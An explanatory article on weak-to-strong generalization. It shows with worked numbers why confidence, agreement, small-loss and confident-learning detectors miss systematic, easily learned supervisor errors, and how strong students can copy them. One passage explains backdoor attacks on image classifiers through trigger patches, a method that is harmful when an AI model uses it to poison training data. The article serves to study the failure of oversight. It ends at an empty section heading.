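# Systematic, easily learned supervisor errors that confidence- and loss-based detectors miss

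## What are systematic, easily learned supervisor errors?

Systematic, easily learned supervisor errors are wrong training labels that follow a simple rule. The supervisor, a person or model that labels examples for another model to learn from, gets one recognisable kind of example wrong every time, with no sign of doubt. A grader who accepts any answer with a citation makes this kind of error.

Researchers have studied mislabelled data since the 1980s, often assuming that mistakes depend only on an example's class. Interest in systematic errors has grown along with concern about AI systems that outperform the people who train them. Such a system could learn its supervisors' habitual mistakes as part of the task. Common methods for finding bad labels could also miss these mistakes, because a confident, consistent error looks much like a correct label.

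### Training a strong model on weak labels

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. People compare or grade a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they rated highly. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, studies what happens when they can't, using a small language model in the human's place to supervise a much larger one. The procedure has three steps.

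1. Make the weak supervisor. Researchers fine-tune a small model on true labels, meaning that they take a model with general training and train it further on one task. The small model then labels a fresh set of examples. Its answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels.
2. Train the strong student. A larger model learns the task from the weak labels alone.
3. Train the ceiling. Another copy of the larger model learns the task from true labels, which shows how well it can do under perfect supervision.

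The researchers then test the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on the same questions and grade their responses against the true answers. They can do this only because they chose a task whose answers they already know, whereas nobody has the answers in the situation the experiment imitates.

Burns and colleagues reason that a large student model can outperform its weaker supervisor because it already has much of the relevant knowledge from its general training, so the weak labels only have to show it which task to do. But the training also rewards the student for matching the supervisor, even where the supervisor is wrong. How far the student improves on its supervisor depends a good deal on whether those wrong labels are easy to match.

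The usual score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling score − supervisor's score)

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used the language model Llama2-7B to supervise a stronger one, Mistral-7B, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The supervisor scored 40.4%, the student 50.9% and the ceiling 59.4%. The student gained 10.5 of a possible 19.0 points, a PGR of about 0.55. A PGR of 1 would mean that the weak labels had worked as well as true ones. PGR falls below zero when the student is less accurate than its supervisor. On a set of everyday ethical judgements, the same student scored 73.4% and its supervisor 79.0%, for a PGR of about −0.52.

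A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, however capable it was. A PGR between 0 and 1 is harder to interpret because it is an average over the whole test. A student could correct all of its supervisor's scattered errors, copy one systematic error every time, and still have a fairly high PGR.

### Random, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Label noise means wrong labels in a data set. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sorts the main types by what the chance of a wrong label depends on.

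With random noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, say 5%, regardless of what the example looks like or which class it belongs to.

With class-conditional noise the chance depends on the true class and on nothing else. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, give the example of a large image collection in which a leopard is more likely to carry the label "jaguar" than the label "bathtub". Under this assumption every leopard picture runs the same risk, the sharp portrait as much as the blurred one. In symbols:

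P(weak label | input, true class) = P(weak label | true class)

A single table can then describe all the noise in the data set, with a row for each true class, a column for each recorded label, and a probability in each cell.

With instance-dependent noise that equation fails, because the risk of a wrong label depends on the input itself. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) illustrates this with a handwritten 4. As the strokes thicken, the open top of the digit closes and a label of 9 becomes more plausible. A cleanly written 4 does not carry that risk. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of this noise in human labelling to how people perceive things. Annotators tend to judge an item by its parts, so a wrong belief about what a part signifies produces a wrong label wherever that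 part appears.

*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupted the same set of labels ten times with each kind of noise and counted how often each item was mislabeled. Class-dependent noise spread errors evenly across the items in a class, while instance-dependent noise, which a language model generated in this comparison, repeatedly mislabeled the same items.

Theorists usually make instance-dependent noise tractable by assuming a limit on it. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) consider tasks with two classes and give each input two error rates, one for when its true label is positive and one for when it is negative. Class-conditional noise is the special case in which both rates are constant across inputs. Menon and colleagues assume that the two rates sum to less than 1 at every input,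 which guarantees that the recorded label always carries some information about the true one.

The grader who accepts every cited answer breaks that assumption. Among cited answers, this grader rejects true ones with probability 0 and accepts false ones with probability 1. These error rates sum to exactly 1, so the grader's label doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. This can also happen in practice. Diochnos points out that a trained model that labels data for further training can be systematically biased in some part of its domain and give wrong labels there more than half the time. Burns and colleagues class their weak supervisors' errors as instance-dependent, and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

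### Confidence, dependence on the input, and a learnable rule

Instance-dependent noise is a broad category, and a lot of it is fairly easy to notice or does the student little harm. The errors at issue here combine three properties:

- The supervisor is confident. A model gives the wrong label a high probability. A person gives it without hesitation, and would give it again.
- The error depends on the input. It falls on examples that share some feature, and spares other examples of the same true class.
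- A simple rule predicts the error, and the student can learn that rule.

Burns and colleagues warn of "systematic errors that are easy to learn". Such errors depend on the input and follow a learnable rule, and both properties affect whether the student will copy them. Confidence also belongs in the definition because it affects whether anyone will notice the error.

Whether an error is easy to learn depends on the student. An error is simulable if the student can predict it from its own features, the properties of an input that it represents internally. An error that one student reproduces exactly may look like random noise to another. Li and Cai (2026) express this idea mathematically in *Accuracy Is Not Value*: a student inherits the components of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

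A rule that is simple for a model may not be obvious to a person. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that data sets may contain features that stand out to a model more than truth does and that people cannot detect. To imitate the problem, they planted features that people can see, such as extra punctuation or a change of tense. Side effects of data collection are other candidates. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) mentions accidental links between labels and demographic groups, or between labels and the way the data were acquired.

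An error can easily have one or two of the properties and lack the rest. The cases in this table are invented.

| Error | Supervisor confident? | Depends on the input? | Learnable rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater who is sure of the answer clicks the wrong button | Yes | No | No |
| A rater guesses on borderline cases, with no lean either way | No | Yes | No |
| An annotator has learned the wrong word and calls every leopard a jaguar | Yes | No, only on the class | Yes |
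| A small model has memorised wrong dates for a few unrelated battles | Yes | Yes | No |
| A classifier falls back on "cat" in dim photographs, with a probability of 51% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A grader marks every answer with a citation as correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each near miss has a weakness that the citation error lacks. The wrong dates recur whenever the same battles do, but they follow no pattern, so the student would have to memorise each one and would learn nothing that applies to new questions. The leopard mistake shows up in the class totals, because the finished data set contains no leopards. For the dim photographs, the classifier's own probabilities show that it was close to guessing. Such uncertainty often accompanies instance-dependent noise. In the graph-data experiment, models tended to be less certain about the items that the noise corrupted most often.

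### Four checks for bad labels

A trusted label is one known to be correct. Trusted labels are usually scarce or expensive, so people who train models often use checks that don't need them. Four such checks are common.

A supervisor-confidence check keeps the labels to which the supervisor gave a high probability. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) compares this check with other selection rules for weak-to-strong training.

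An agreement check accepts a label if a supervisor gives the same answer across repeated samples or rephrased prompts, or if several supervisors agree. For example, Guo and Yang shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions and kept the half of the questions on which the supervisor's answers varied least.

Loss measures how badly a model's prediction fits the given label. A small-loss filter keeps the low-loss examples, based on the reasoning in *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) that neural networks learn clean and easy patterns first and memorise wrong labels later.

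Confident learning, a method from Northcutt and colleagues, flags an example's label when a model that did not train on that example gives another class a probability that meets the class's threshold. Each class's threshold is the average probability the model gives that class on examples labelled with it.

Northcutt and colleagues' confident learning method assumes class-conditional noise. Uzunoğlu and colleagues observe that signals such as confidence and agreement often assign high trust to confident errors.

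### A running example

A made-up data set helps to compare how detectors and students treat systematic and random errors. In it, a weak supervisor marks answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, and some of the answers include a citation.

A citation could plausibly fool a supervisor. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests AI judges with questions such as what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The true answer is a plain "nothing in particular", while the false one says that a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." documented that the phone dies. People are susceptible too. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' preferences between answers from language models with web search, and found that irrelevant citations were associated with higher preference almost as strongly as supporting ones.

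The invented supervisor, which accepts every cited answer, is a deliberate simplification, since real supervisors are less uniform. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that two of the four AI judges it examined leaned slightly or strongly against answers with more citations, while the other two showed no significant effect.

A data set contains 10,000 answers, half of them true. Of the 1,000 that carry a citation, 500 are true and 500 false, so having a citation is unrelated to being true in this data set. The supervisor confidently marks all 1,000 cited answers as true. It labels the 9,000 answers without a citation correctly, except for a random 5%.

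| | Answers | True | False | Supervisor's labels | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a citation | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | All "correct" | 500 systematic |
| Without a citation | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 | Right, except for a random 5% | 450 random |

The 500 systematic errors have all three properties: the supervisor makes them with high confidence, they occur only on cited answers, and a student can reproduce them with one short rule ("if there is a citation, say correct"). The 450 random errors follow no rule. Because the two groups are close in size, a check that removes most of one group and leaves the other untouched must be responding to something other than the number of errors.

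## Why do confidence, agreement and loss checks pass these errors?

The four checks flag a label when the supervisor is unsure, its answers vary, or a trained model fits the label badly. Random errors tend to produce at least one of these signs. A supervisor that confidently follows a simple wrong rule produces none of them, and its wrong labels can score better on the checks than most of the correct ones.

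### Supervisor confidence

A supervisor-confidence check assumes that the supervisor gives lower probabilities to its wrong labels than to its right ones. This assumption is reasonable when mistakes come from borderline cases, such as the dim photographs labelled "cat".

Suppose the supervisor in the running example gives a probability of 0.99 to each label on a cited answer and 0.95 to each label on an uncited one. The 0.95 is accurate, but the 0.99 is far too high, because only half of the labels on cited answers are right. A developer who keeps the half of the labels with the highest probabilities keeps those on all 1,000 cited answers and on 4,000 uncited ones. Those 5,000 labels include 500 systematic errors and about 200 random ones, so the error rate rises from 9.5% to 14%.

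Even a developer with trusted labels could miss the problem by looking only at averages. Across the whole data set, the supervisor's average confidence is 95.4% and its accuracy is 90.5%, so it looks slightly overconfident. On the cited answers alone, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 49 points.

The confidence of real language models carries some information about errors that they repeat, but much less than about other errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four language models science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They measured how often a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

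The probability that a model gave its own answer scored 0.65 to 0.86 at detecting errors that varied from sample to sample, but only 0.46 to 0.63 at detecting self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75.

### Agreement between answers

An agreement check assumes that wrong answers scatter while right ones repeat. Suppose a developer asks the supervisor to label each answer three times and takes the majority vote. If the random errors are independent from one vote to the next, the majority is wrong on an uncited answer with probability

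3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007.

The random error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%, cutting the number of random errors from 450 to about 65. All 500 systematic errors remain, because the supervisor accepts every cited answer in all three votes. More votes would remove nearly all the remaining random errors, but the error rate of the whole data set would never fall below 5%.

Requiring all three votes to agree doesn't help either. The developer would then discard about 1,280 of the uncited answers and keep all the cited ones, so 5.7% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

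The calculation assumes that errors are independent across votes. A supervisor that has memorised a wrong date will repeat it in every vote, so agreement checks remove only errors that change between votes.

Tan and colleagues tested this with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, the best of the methods that needed no training, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This failure is almost automatic, because self-consistent errors are by definition those on which the samples agree.

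Their count of these errors is more informative. Across nine models from two families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, agreement checks will catch a smaller share of mistakes as supervisors improve.

Changing the prompt between votes helps expose an error only if the change affects the feature that causes it. Guo and Yang shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions, which can expose a supervisor that tends to choose the first option. Shuffling would not expose a supervisor that tends to choose whichever option contains a citation, because the citation moves with the option.

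Using several different supervisors is a tougher test, because an error passes only if they share it. Many errors are specific to one model. Tan and colleagues report that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But a majority vote still fails when most of the supervisors make the same error. For example, two supervisors that accept citations without checking them will outvote a third that checks.

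### Training loss

A small-loss filter relies on a model fitting right labels better than wrong ones. A student might learn the general patterns in the weak labels before it memorises individual exceptions. At that point it can tell true answers from false ones, and it has also learned that the supervisor marks every answer with a citation as correct.

Such a student gives each label with roughly the same probability as the supervisor. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) derive this from the usual training objective in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*. The loss on a label is −ln p, where p is the student's probability for that label, and the average loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies of the weak labels. For uncited answers, those frequencies are 0.95 for the right label and 0.05 for the wrong one. For cited answers,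 the supervisor's label has a frequency of 1. A network can approach a probability of 1 but not reach it, so the table uses 0.99.

| Answer and weak label | Number | Student's probability for the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and true, marked correct | 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Cited and false, marked correct | 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Uncited, labelled rightly | 8,550 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Uncited, labelled wrongly at random | 450 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

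The systematic errors have a lower loss than the 8,550 correct labels on uncited answers, and the same loss as the correct labels on cited ones. If the developer drops the 450 labels with the highest loss, they remove all the random errors but none of the systematic ones. That leaves 500 wrong labels out of 9,550, so the label error rate falls from 9.5% to 5.2%.

A student trained on the filtered labels still gets every false cited answer wrong. The first student already gave the right verdict on uncited answers, since it put 0.95 on the truth. So in this simple case, the filter almost halves the number of wrong labels but changes none of the student's verdicts, and both students are right 95% of the time.

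A stricter filter makes matters worse, because the next labels to go are right ones.

| Labels dropped, highest loss first | Labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 950 | 9.5% |
| 450 | 9,550 | 500 | 5.2% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

Gui and colleagues also showed that, under class-conditional noise, the filter is safe when each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other label, and more often than any other class receives that label. Then, among examples with the same recorded label, the correctly labeled ones have lower loss than the mislabeled ones.

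The totals in the running example pass this test easily. The supervisor marks 95.5% of true answers as correct and 85.5% of false answers as incorrect. A developer who knew these rates exactly might conclude that the filter would work, and would expect a loss of −ln 0.145 = 1.93 on a false answer marked correct. In fact, the 500 cited answers of this kind have a loss of 0.01, and the 225 uncited ones have a loss of 3.00. The condition fails among the cited answers, because the supervisor marks every false one as correct. A table organised by class doesn't show this.

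The filter also failed in practice when Gui and colleagues broke their own condition. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and gave half or more of the images in certain classes the label of another class. Some wrong labels then had lower loss than right ones. They left instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the input, to future work. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), using CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong in each case. They found that instance-dependent noise was more likely to cause overfitting and reported that small-loss selection works well only when the noise does not depend on the input.

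Other detectors that track a model during training rely on similar assumptions. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) uses the margin, which is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. It hypothesizes that wrong labels have smaller margins on average. In the running example, the margins in log-odds are about −2.9 for a random error, 2.9 for a correct label on an uncited answer, and 4.6 for a systematic error.

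*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that a model stays uncertain about mislabelled images and keeps predicting labels other than the ones given. With a false cited answer, however, the student is nearly certain and agrees with the supervisor.

### Why a wrong rule is easy to fit

The small-loss filter works on random noise because networks learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) established this order by comparing training on real data with training on noise.

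Each training example pushes the network's parameters toward a better fit to its label. As the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains, examples that share a pattern push in consistent directions, so the network learns the pattern quickly. Random errors push in conflicting directions, so their effects partly cancel out. Early in training, the network therefore fits most of the right labels and few of the wrong ones.

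During that period, loss is a good guide to random errors. *Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) ranked 45,000 CIFAR-10 images by loss after random noise had corrupted 40% of the labels. Of the 5,000 images with the highest loss, 91.5% had wrong labels. Even with random errors, unusual images with correct labels also tend to have high loss, so a loss-based filter discards many of them.

Detection also depends on when the developer filters the data. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that most selection methods rely on the network fitting correct labels before wrong ones. The developer therefore has to filter after the network has learned the correct labels but before it begins to memorise the wrong ones.

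A systematic error doesn't fit this account, because a simple wrong rule is itself a general pattern. In the running example, 1,000 labels support the rule "if there is a citation, say correct", and none contradict it. The rule that labels follow the truth has more support but also 950 exceptions. The student can fit all 500 false cited answers by learning one association, so it doesn't need to memorise them later as exceptions.

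Security research offers direct evidence that networks can learn such an association before they learn the real task. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a feature, called a trigger, to part of the training data so that the model will link it to a class the attacker has chosen. The trigger can be a small patch in the corner of a photograph. Like the citation, the patch is unrelated to the content being labeled but reliably accompanies one label.

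In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss. For every attack, loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the nine, loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data). *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes the same early drop as a common feature of poisoned data.

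Attackers choose triggers that models learn easily, so these results probably overstate how fast a student would learn a supervisor's systematic error. Loss fell somewhat more slowly for two of the nine attacks, which used subtler features. If a rule took longer to learn than the task itself, the wrong labels would have high loss at first, and a small-loss filter might catch them. But Li and colleagues' defence begins by isolating the examples with the *lowest* loss, which a small-loss filter treats as most likely to be correct. Low loss shows that a label fits a pattern the model has learned, but that pattern may be wrong.

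Label noise can also contain such errors without an attacker. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, gave 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, using artificial instance-dependent noise. They trained a network and recorded when it first predicted each wrong label in two consecutive epochs. Then they divided the mislabeled images into five groups of 4,000, from the earliest learned to the latest, and trained a new network on each group together with the 30,000 correctly labeled images.

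All five networks had the same share of wrong labels, about 12%, but the one whose wrong labels were learned earliest did worst on new images. In a similar test with 20% noise, 53.8% of the early-learned errors lay closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of the true class in the network's internal representation, compared with 5.4% of the other errors. One example was an aeroplane against a large area of sea, labelled "ship". A filter that treats early-learned labels as correct would keep the most harmful errors.

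### Confident learning

Confident learning flags a label if the probability of another class reaches that class's threshold t, its average over the examples with that label.

In the running example, 4,500 answers have the label "incorrect". Of these, 4,275 are false, and the student gives each a 0.95 probability of being incorrect. The other 225 are true answers that the supervisor mislabelled at random, and the student gives each a probability of 0.05. So

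t(incorrect) = (4,275 × 0.95 + 225 × 0.05) ÷ 4,500 = 0.905.

The same calculation for the 5,500 answers with the label "correct" gives a threshold of about 0.92. Now consider three answers with wrong labels.

- For a false uncited answer marked correct, the student gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.95. That exceeds 0.905, so the method flags the label.
- For a true uncited answer marked incorrect, the student gives "correct" a probability of 0.95. That exceeds 0.92, so the method flags this label too.
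- For a false *cited* answer marked correct, the student gives "incorrect" a probability of about 0.01. The method leaves the label alone.

Confident learning therefore finds all 450 random errors and none of the 500 systematic ones. It estimates that 4.5% of the labels are wrong, when the real figure is 9.5%. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because when an example passes the thresholds of two classes, the method assigns it to the more probable one, which for a false cited answer is still "correct".

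Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe two ways the method can fail. The first occurs when the probability of a wrong class passes that class's threshold, so the method puts the example in the wrong group. This can produce false alarms, and they suggest odd pictures as examples, such as a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane. The second occurs when the probability of the true class falls below its threshold, so the method misses the error. The false cited answers are an extreme case of this second failure.

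Their analysis measures how far the model's probability is from an ideal one. Under class-conditional noise, the ideal probability of the label "incorrect" is the same for every false answer. It is 0.855 in the running example, because the supervisor marks 85.5% of false answers as incorrect. The original proof by Northcutt and colleagues allows the model's probability to differ from the ideal if it stays on the same side of the threshold. In one of their examples, a dog photograph has an ideal probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so the model can underestimate the probability by up to 0.1. For a false cited answer, the student's probability of "incorrect" is 0.845 below the ideal.

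The student's probability of 0.01 accurately predicts how the supervisor labels false answers with citations. The mistake is to assume that all false answers are equally likely to be mislabeled.

This assumption can even make the method remove correct labels. Suppose a person checks ten of the 500 false cited answers and corrects their labels to "incorrect". The supervisor's wrong label still covers 98% of the group, so a student that fits these frequencies gives each corrected label a probability of 0.02. The loss on a corrected label is then −ln 0.02 = 3.91, higher than on any random error, so a small-loss filter would discard the corrections first. Confident learning would flag all ten as mistakes. A developer who adds a few trusted labels to the weak ones therefore has to exempt the trusted labels from filtering.

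### Why held-out predictions do not help

Confident learning uses held-out predictions because a model can memorise its training labels, which gives even random errors low loss. Northcutt and colleagues usually divide the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, repeating this until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. This exposes random errors, because nothing in the other three parts would lead the model to predict them.

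A systematic error can survive cross-validation because the rule behind it holds in every fold. In the running example, three folds contain about 750 cited answers, all marked correct. A model trained on them learns the rule and applies it to the 250 cited answers in the fourth fold, including about 125 that are false. It never saw those labels in training, but it predicts them with confidence.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) showed in *Distributional Generalization* that a network can reproduce label errors on new data. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, after labeling a random 30% of the cats as objects. Once the network fitted its training labels perfectly, it classified about 30% of the cats in new images as objects, and the wrong labels had little effect on how it classified other animals. It did this even though the training labels didn't identify cats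 as a separate group.

Their noise was easier to detect than the citation error because it was random within the group. The network still classified about 70% of new cats as animals, so held-out predictions would contradict many of the wrong labels. If every cat were labeled "object", little would contradict the wrong labels.

Natural label errors also provide evidence. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to find suspicious labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and asked people to check them. They then tested 34 existing models on the images whose labels people had corrected. None of the models had trained on these images.

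NASNet-large gave the original wrong label most often, on 19.6% of the images, and ranked 29th of 34 models by the corrected labels. The much smaller ResNet-18 did so least often, on 6.5%, and ranked first. The larger model may have learned systematic errors from its training labels, although Northcutt and colleagues point out that developers' repeated tuning on these test images could also explain the result.

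Even NASNet-large gave the corrected label on 66.3% of these images, so it did not copy most of the errors. But the sample probably understates the problem, because confident learning selected images where a model's prediction disagreed with the label. This method is least likely to select the errors that models reproduce most consistently.

The same researchers had experts examine 1,000 ImageNet images that confident learning had not flagged, and the experts found problems with the labels of 16.0%. Most of these had several valid labels or no good option among those offered. In 3.2% of the images, the experts agreed on a single better label. Confident learning therefore misses many errors, but the check doesn't show how many of them follow a rule.

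### When loss can reveal the errors

These failures depend on the student as well as on the labels. Suppose a student can tell true answers from false ones but cannot represent whether an answer has a citation. It can learn only that the supervisor marks 14.5% of false answers as correct, so for this student the noise is class-conditional. Its loss is 1.93 on every false answer marked correct and less than 0.2 on any right label, so dropping the 950 examples with the highest loss removes every error. Confident learning would also find all 950. The checks fail in the running example because the citation error is simulable for the student there.

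A more realistic exception is a student that strongly prefers the truth from the start. General training may already have taught it to recognise most false answers, with or without a citation. Suppose that before it sees any weak labels, it gives the true verdict a probability of 0.9 on every answer. Each wrong label, random or systematic, then has a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30, and each right label has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11. A small-loss filter applied at this point would catch both kinds of error.

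As the student then trains on the weak labels and learns how the supervisor behaves, its loss on a random error rises from 2.30 to 3.00, while its loss on a systematic error falls from 2.30 to 0.01. The early signal lasts longer if the student firmly favoured the truth and learns the supervisor's rule slowly. Some detection methods use this signal from the student's prior knowledge, but it is weak wherever the student shares the supervisor's mistake from the start.

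An experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives a reason not to expect much time before a network learns easy errors. They first trained a network on only the 30,000 CIFAR-10 images with right labels, then added the wrong labels one group at a time. Even after this clean training, the network learned the group that had been easiest for the original network much faster than the later groups. The images in the easiest group resembled their wrong classes, so the network may never have predicted their right labels confidently.

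## Do strong students copy their supervisors' mistakes?

Strong students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes and correct others. Much of the evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who trained students from the GPT-4 family on weak labels. These models had only general training before the experiment, and the largest had been trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

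The experiments covered three kinds of task.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR from plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions and ethical judgements | One of two classes | Above 0.2 even for very large gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 for the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps |
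| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, though often only slightly. A low PGR doesn't prove that a student is copying its supervisor's mistakes, because new mistakes also lower PGR. The researchers looked for copying by comparing the students' answers with the supervisors' and tracking accuracy during training.

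### Signs of copying

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test inputs on which the student makes the same prediction as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three kinds of task.

Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. A student that made no mistakes would agree with it on exactly those 70. If a student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of their shared answers must be wrong.

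The student's own accuracy gives the exact number. Say the student is right on 76 questions. Let r be the number of right answers the two share, and c the number of the supervisor's 30 errors that the student repeats. Then

r + c = 80 and r + (30 − c) = 76,

so r = 63 and c = 17. The student is six points more accurate than its supervisor and still repeats more than half of its errors. On any two-choice task, agreement above the student's own accuracy means that the student repeats most of the supervisor's errors.

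A student can repeat its supervisor's error without having copied it. Some questions are hard for both models, and when there are only two choices, a student that goes wrong by itself gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. But shared difficulty cannot explain why a student would answer well early in training and worse later.

Students copied their supervisors' mistakes when the capability gap between them was large. On reward modelling, the students' accuracy against the true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. They had seen each example at most once, so they were probably learning general patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising repeated examples, as in ordinary overfitting. Where the gap was small, accuracy typically rose throughout.

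Unpredictable errors don't seem to have this effect on large networks. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) studied training data with a considerable share of unpredictable labels. In the larger, deeper networks, memorising those labels caused almost no decline in test performance, and stopping early had no visible benefit. Theoretical work on shallow networks supports the opposite conclusion, so the contrast with the language-model students is only suggestive.

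*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reproduces the rise and fall in a simple artificial setting. With plenty of data, a student whose training stops early enough provably predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In the experiments, longer training often lowered accuracy to the supervisor's level or below.

Burns and colleagues estimated how much this decline lowered performance by stopping training at the step where accuracy on the true labels peaked. Compared with the end of training, this raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. Picking the best of many noisy measurements probably exaggerates both gains a little.

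Nobody could use this method in practice, because it needs the true labels. A developer could instead stop training when the student best predicts held-out weak labels, but on language tasks this gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping by the true labels. As with confident learning, the held-out labels still contain the supervisor's systematic errors.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

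Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less than smaller students did on all three kinds of task, even though larger students have more capacity to learn a supervisor's habits. On language tasks, agreement fell especially steeply with student size on the questions that the supervisor got wrong.

Part of this fall may have little to do with copying, because a larger model knows more and so makes fewer mistakes of its own that happen to match the supervisor's. Less agreement also doesn't always mean more right answers. On chess puzzles, both agreement and PGR fell as student size increased. A chess position offers many moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's wrong move and still not find the right one. Some large students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

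The researchers think this happens because pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. They cite earlier studies of distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Students in those studies also struggled to match their teachers' predictions, even with enough capacity to do so.

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated part of the experiment with open models, describes the process in terms of prior beliefs and evidence. Because the supervisor's habits produced the weak labels, the labels are better evidence of those habits than of the truth. But the student's general training has given it a strong prior toward the truth, which can outweigh the labels when there are few examples.

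If strong students copy their supervisors' mistakes, they should copy more as the data grow. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports this pattern for language models that learned from a smaller teacher's outputs on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (pieces of text). The larger student did better than its teacher only when the data were limited. With enough tokens, its loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. The task was general text prediction, so these token counts are a poor guide to how many weak labels would produce copying in fine-tuning. The chess students, by comparison, learned from 50,000 puzzles.

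The theory that Li and Cai develop makes the same point from another direction. For a simple student that keeps only what it can represent, they show that

gain over the supervisor = supervisor error the student cannot represent − truth the student cannot represent,

where both terms are average squares. If the student can represent the whole truth, the second term is zero, and the gain equals the student's disagreement with its supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) established that link between gain and disagreement. But if the student can represent the supervisor's errors as well, both terms are zero. It then copies the supervisor exactly.

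On its own, this theory predicts that ever larger students will eventually copy all of their supervisors' mistakes. More unlabelled data wouldn't help either. In the linear models that *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses, extra data reduce only the error of fitting the teacher's labels, and the teacher's own error passes one-to-one into what the student learns. Neither analysis gives the student a prior preference for the truth, which may have protected the large GPT-4-family students.

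I would expect the size trend to be weakest for systematic, easily learned errors, but average agreement can't settle that.

The students' natural supervisors made many kinds of error, so average agreement with those errors doesn't show which kinds a student copied. In the running example, a student that copies all 500 systematic errors and none of the 450 random ones repeats 53% of its supervisor's errors. A student that copies each error with a probability of 53% has about the same agreement score without having learned the citation rule. A larger student could therefore discard more scattered errors, lowering its average agreement, and still follow the rule every time. Burns and colleagues also caution that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than model errors were for these students.

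### The auxiliary confidence loss

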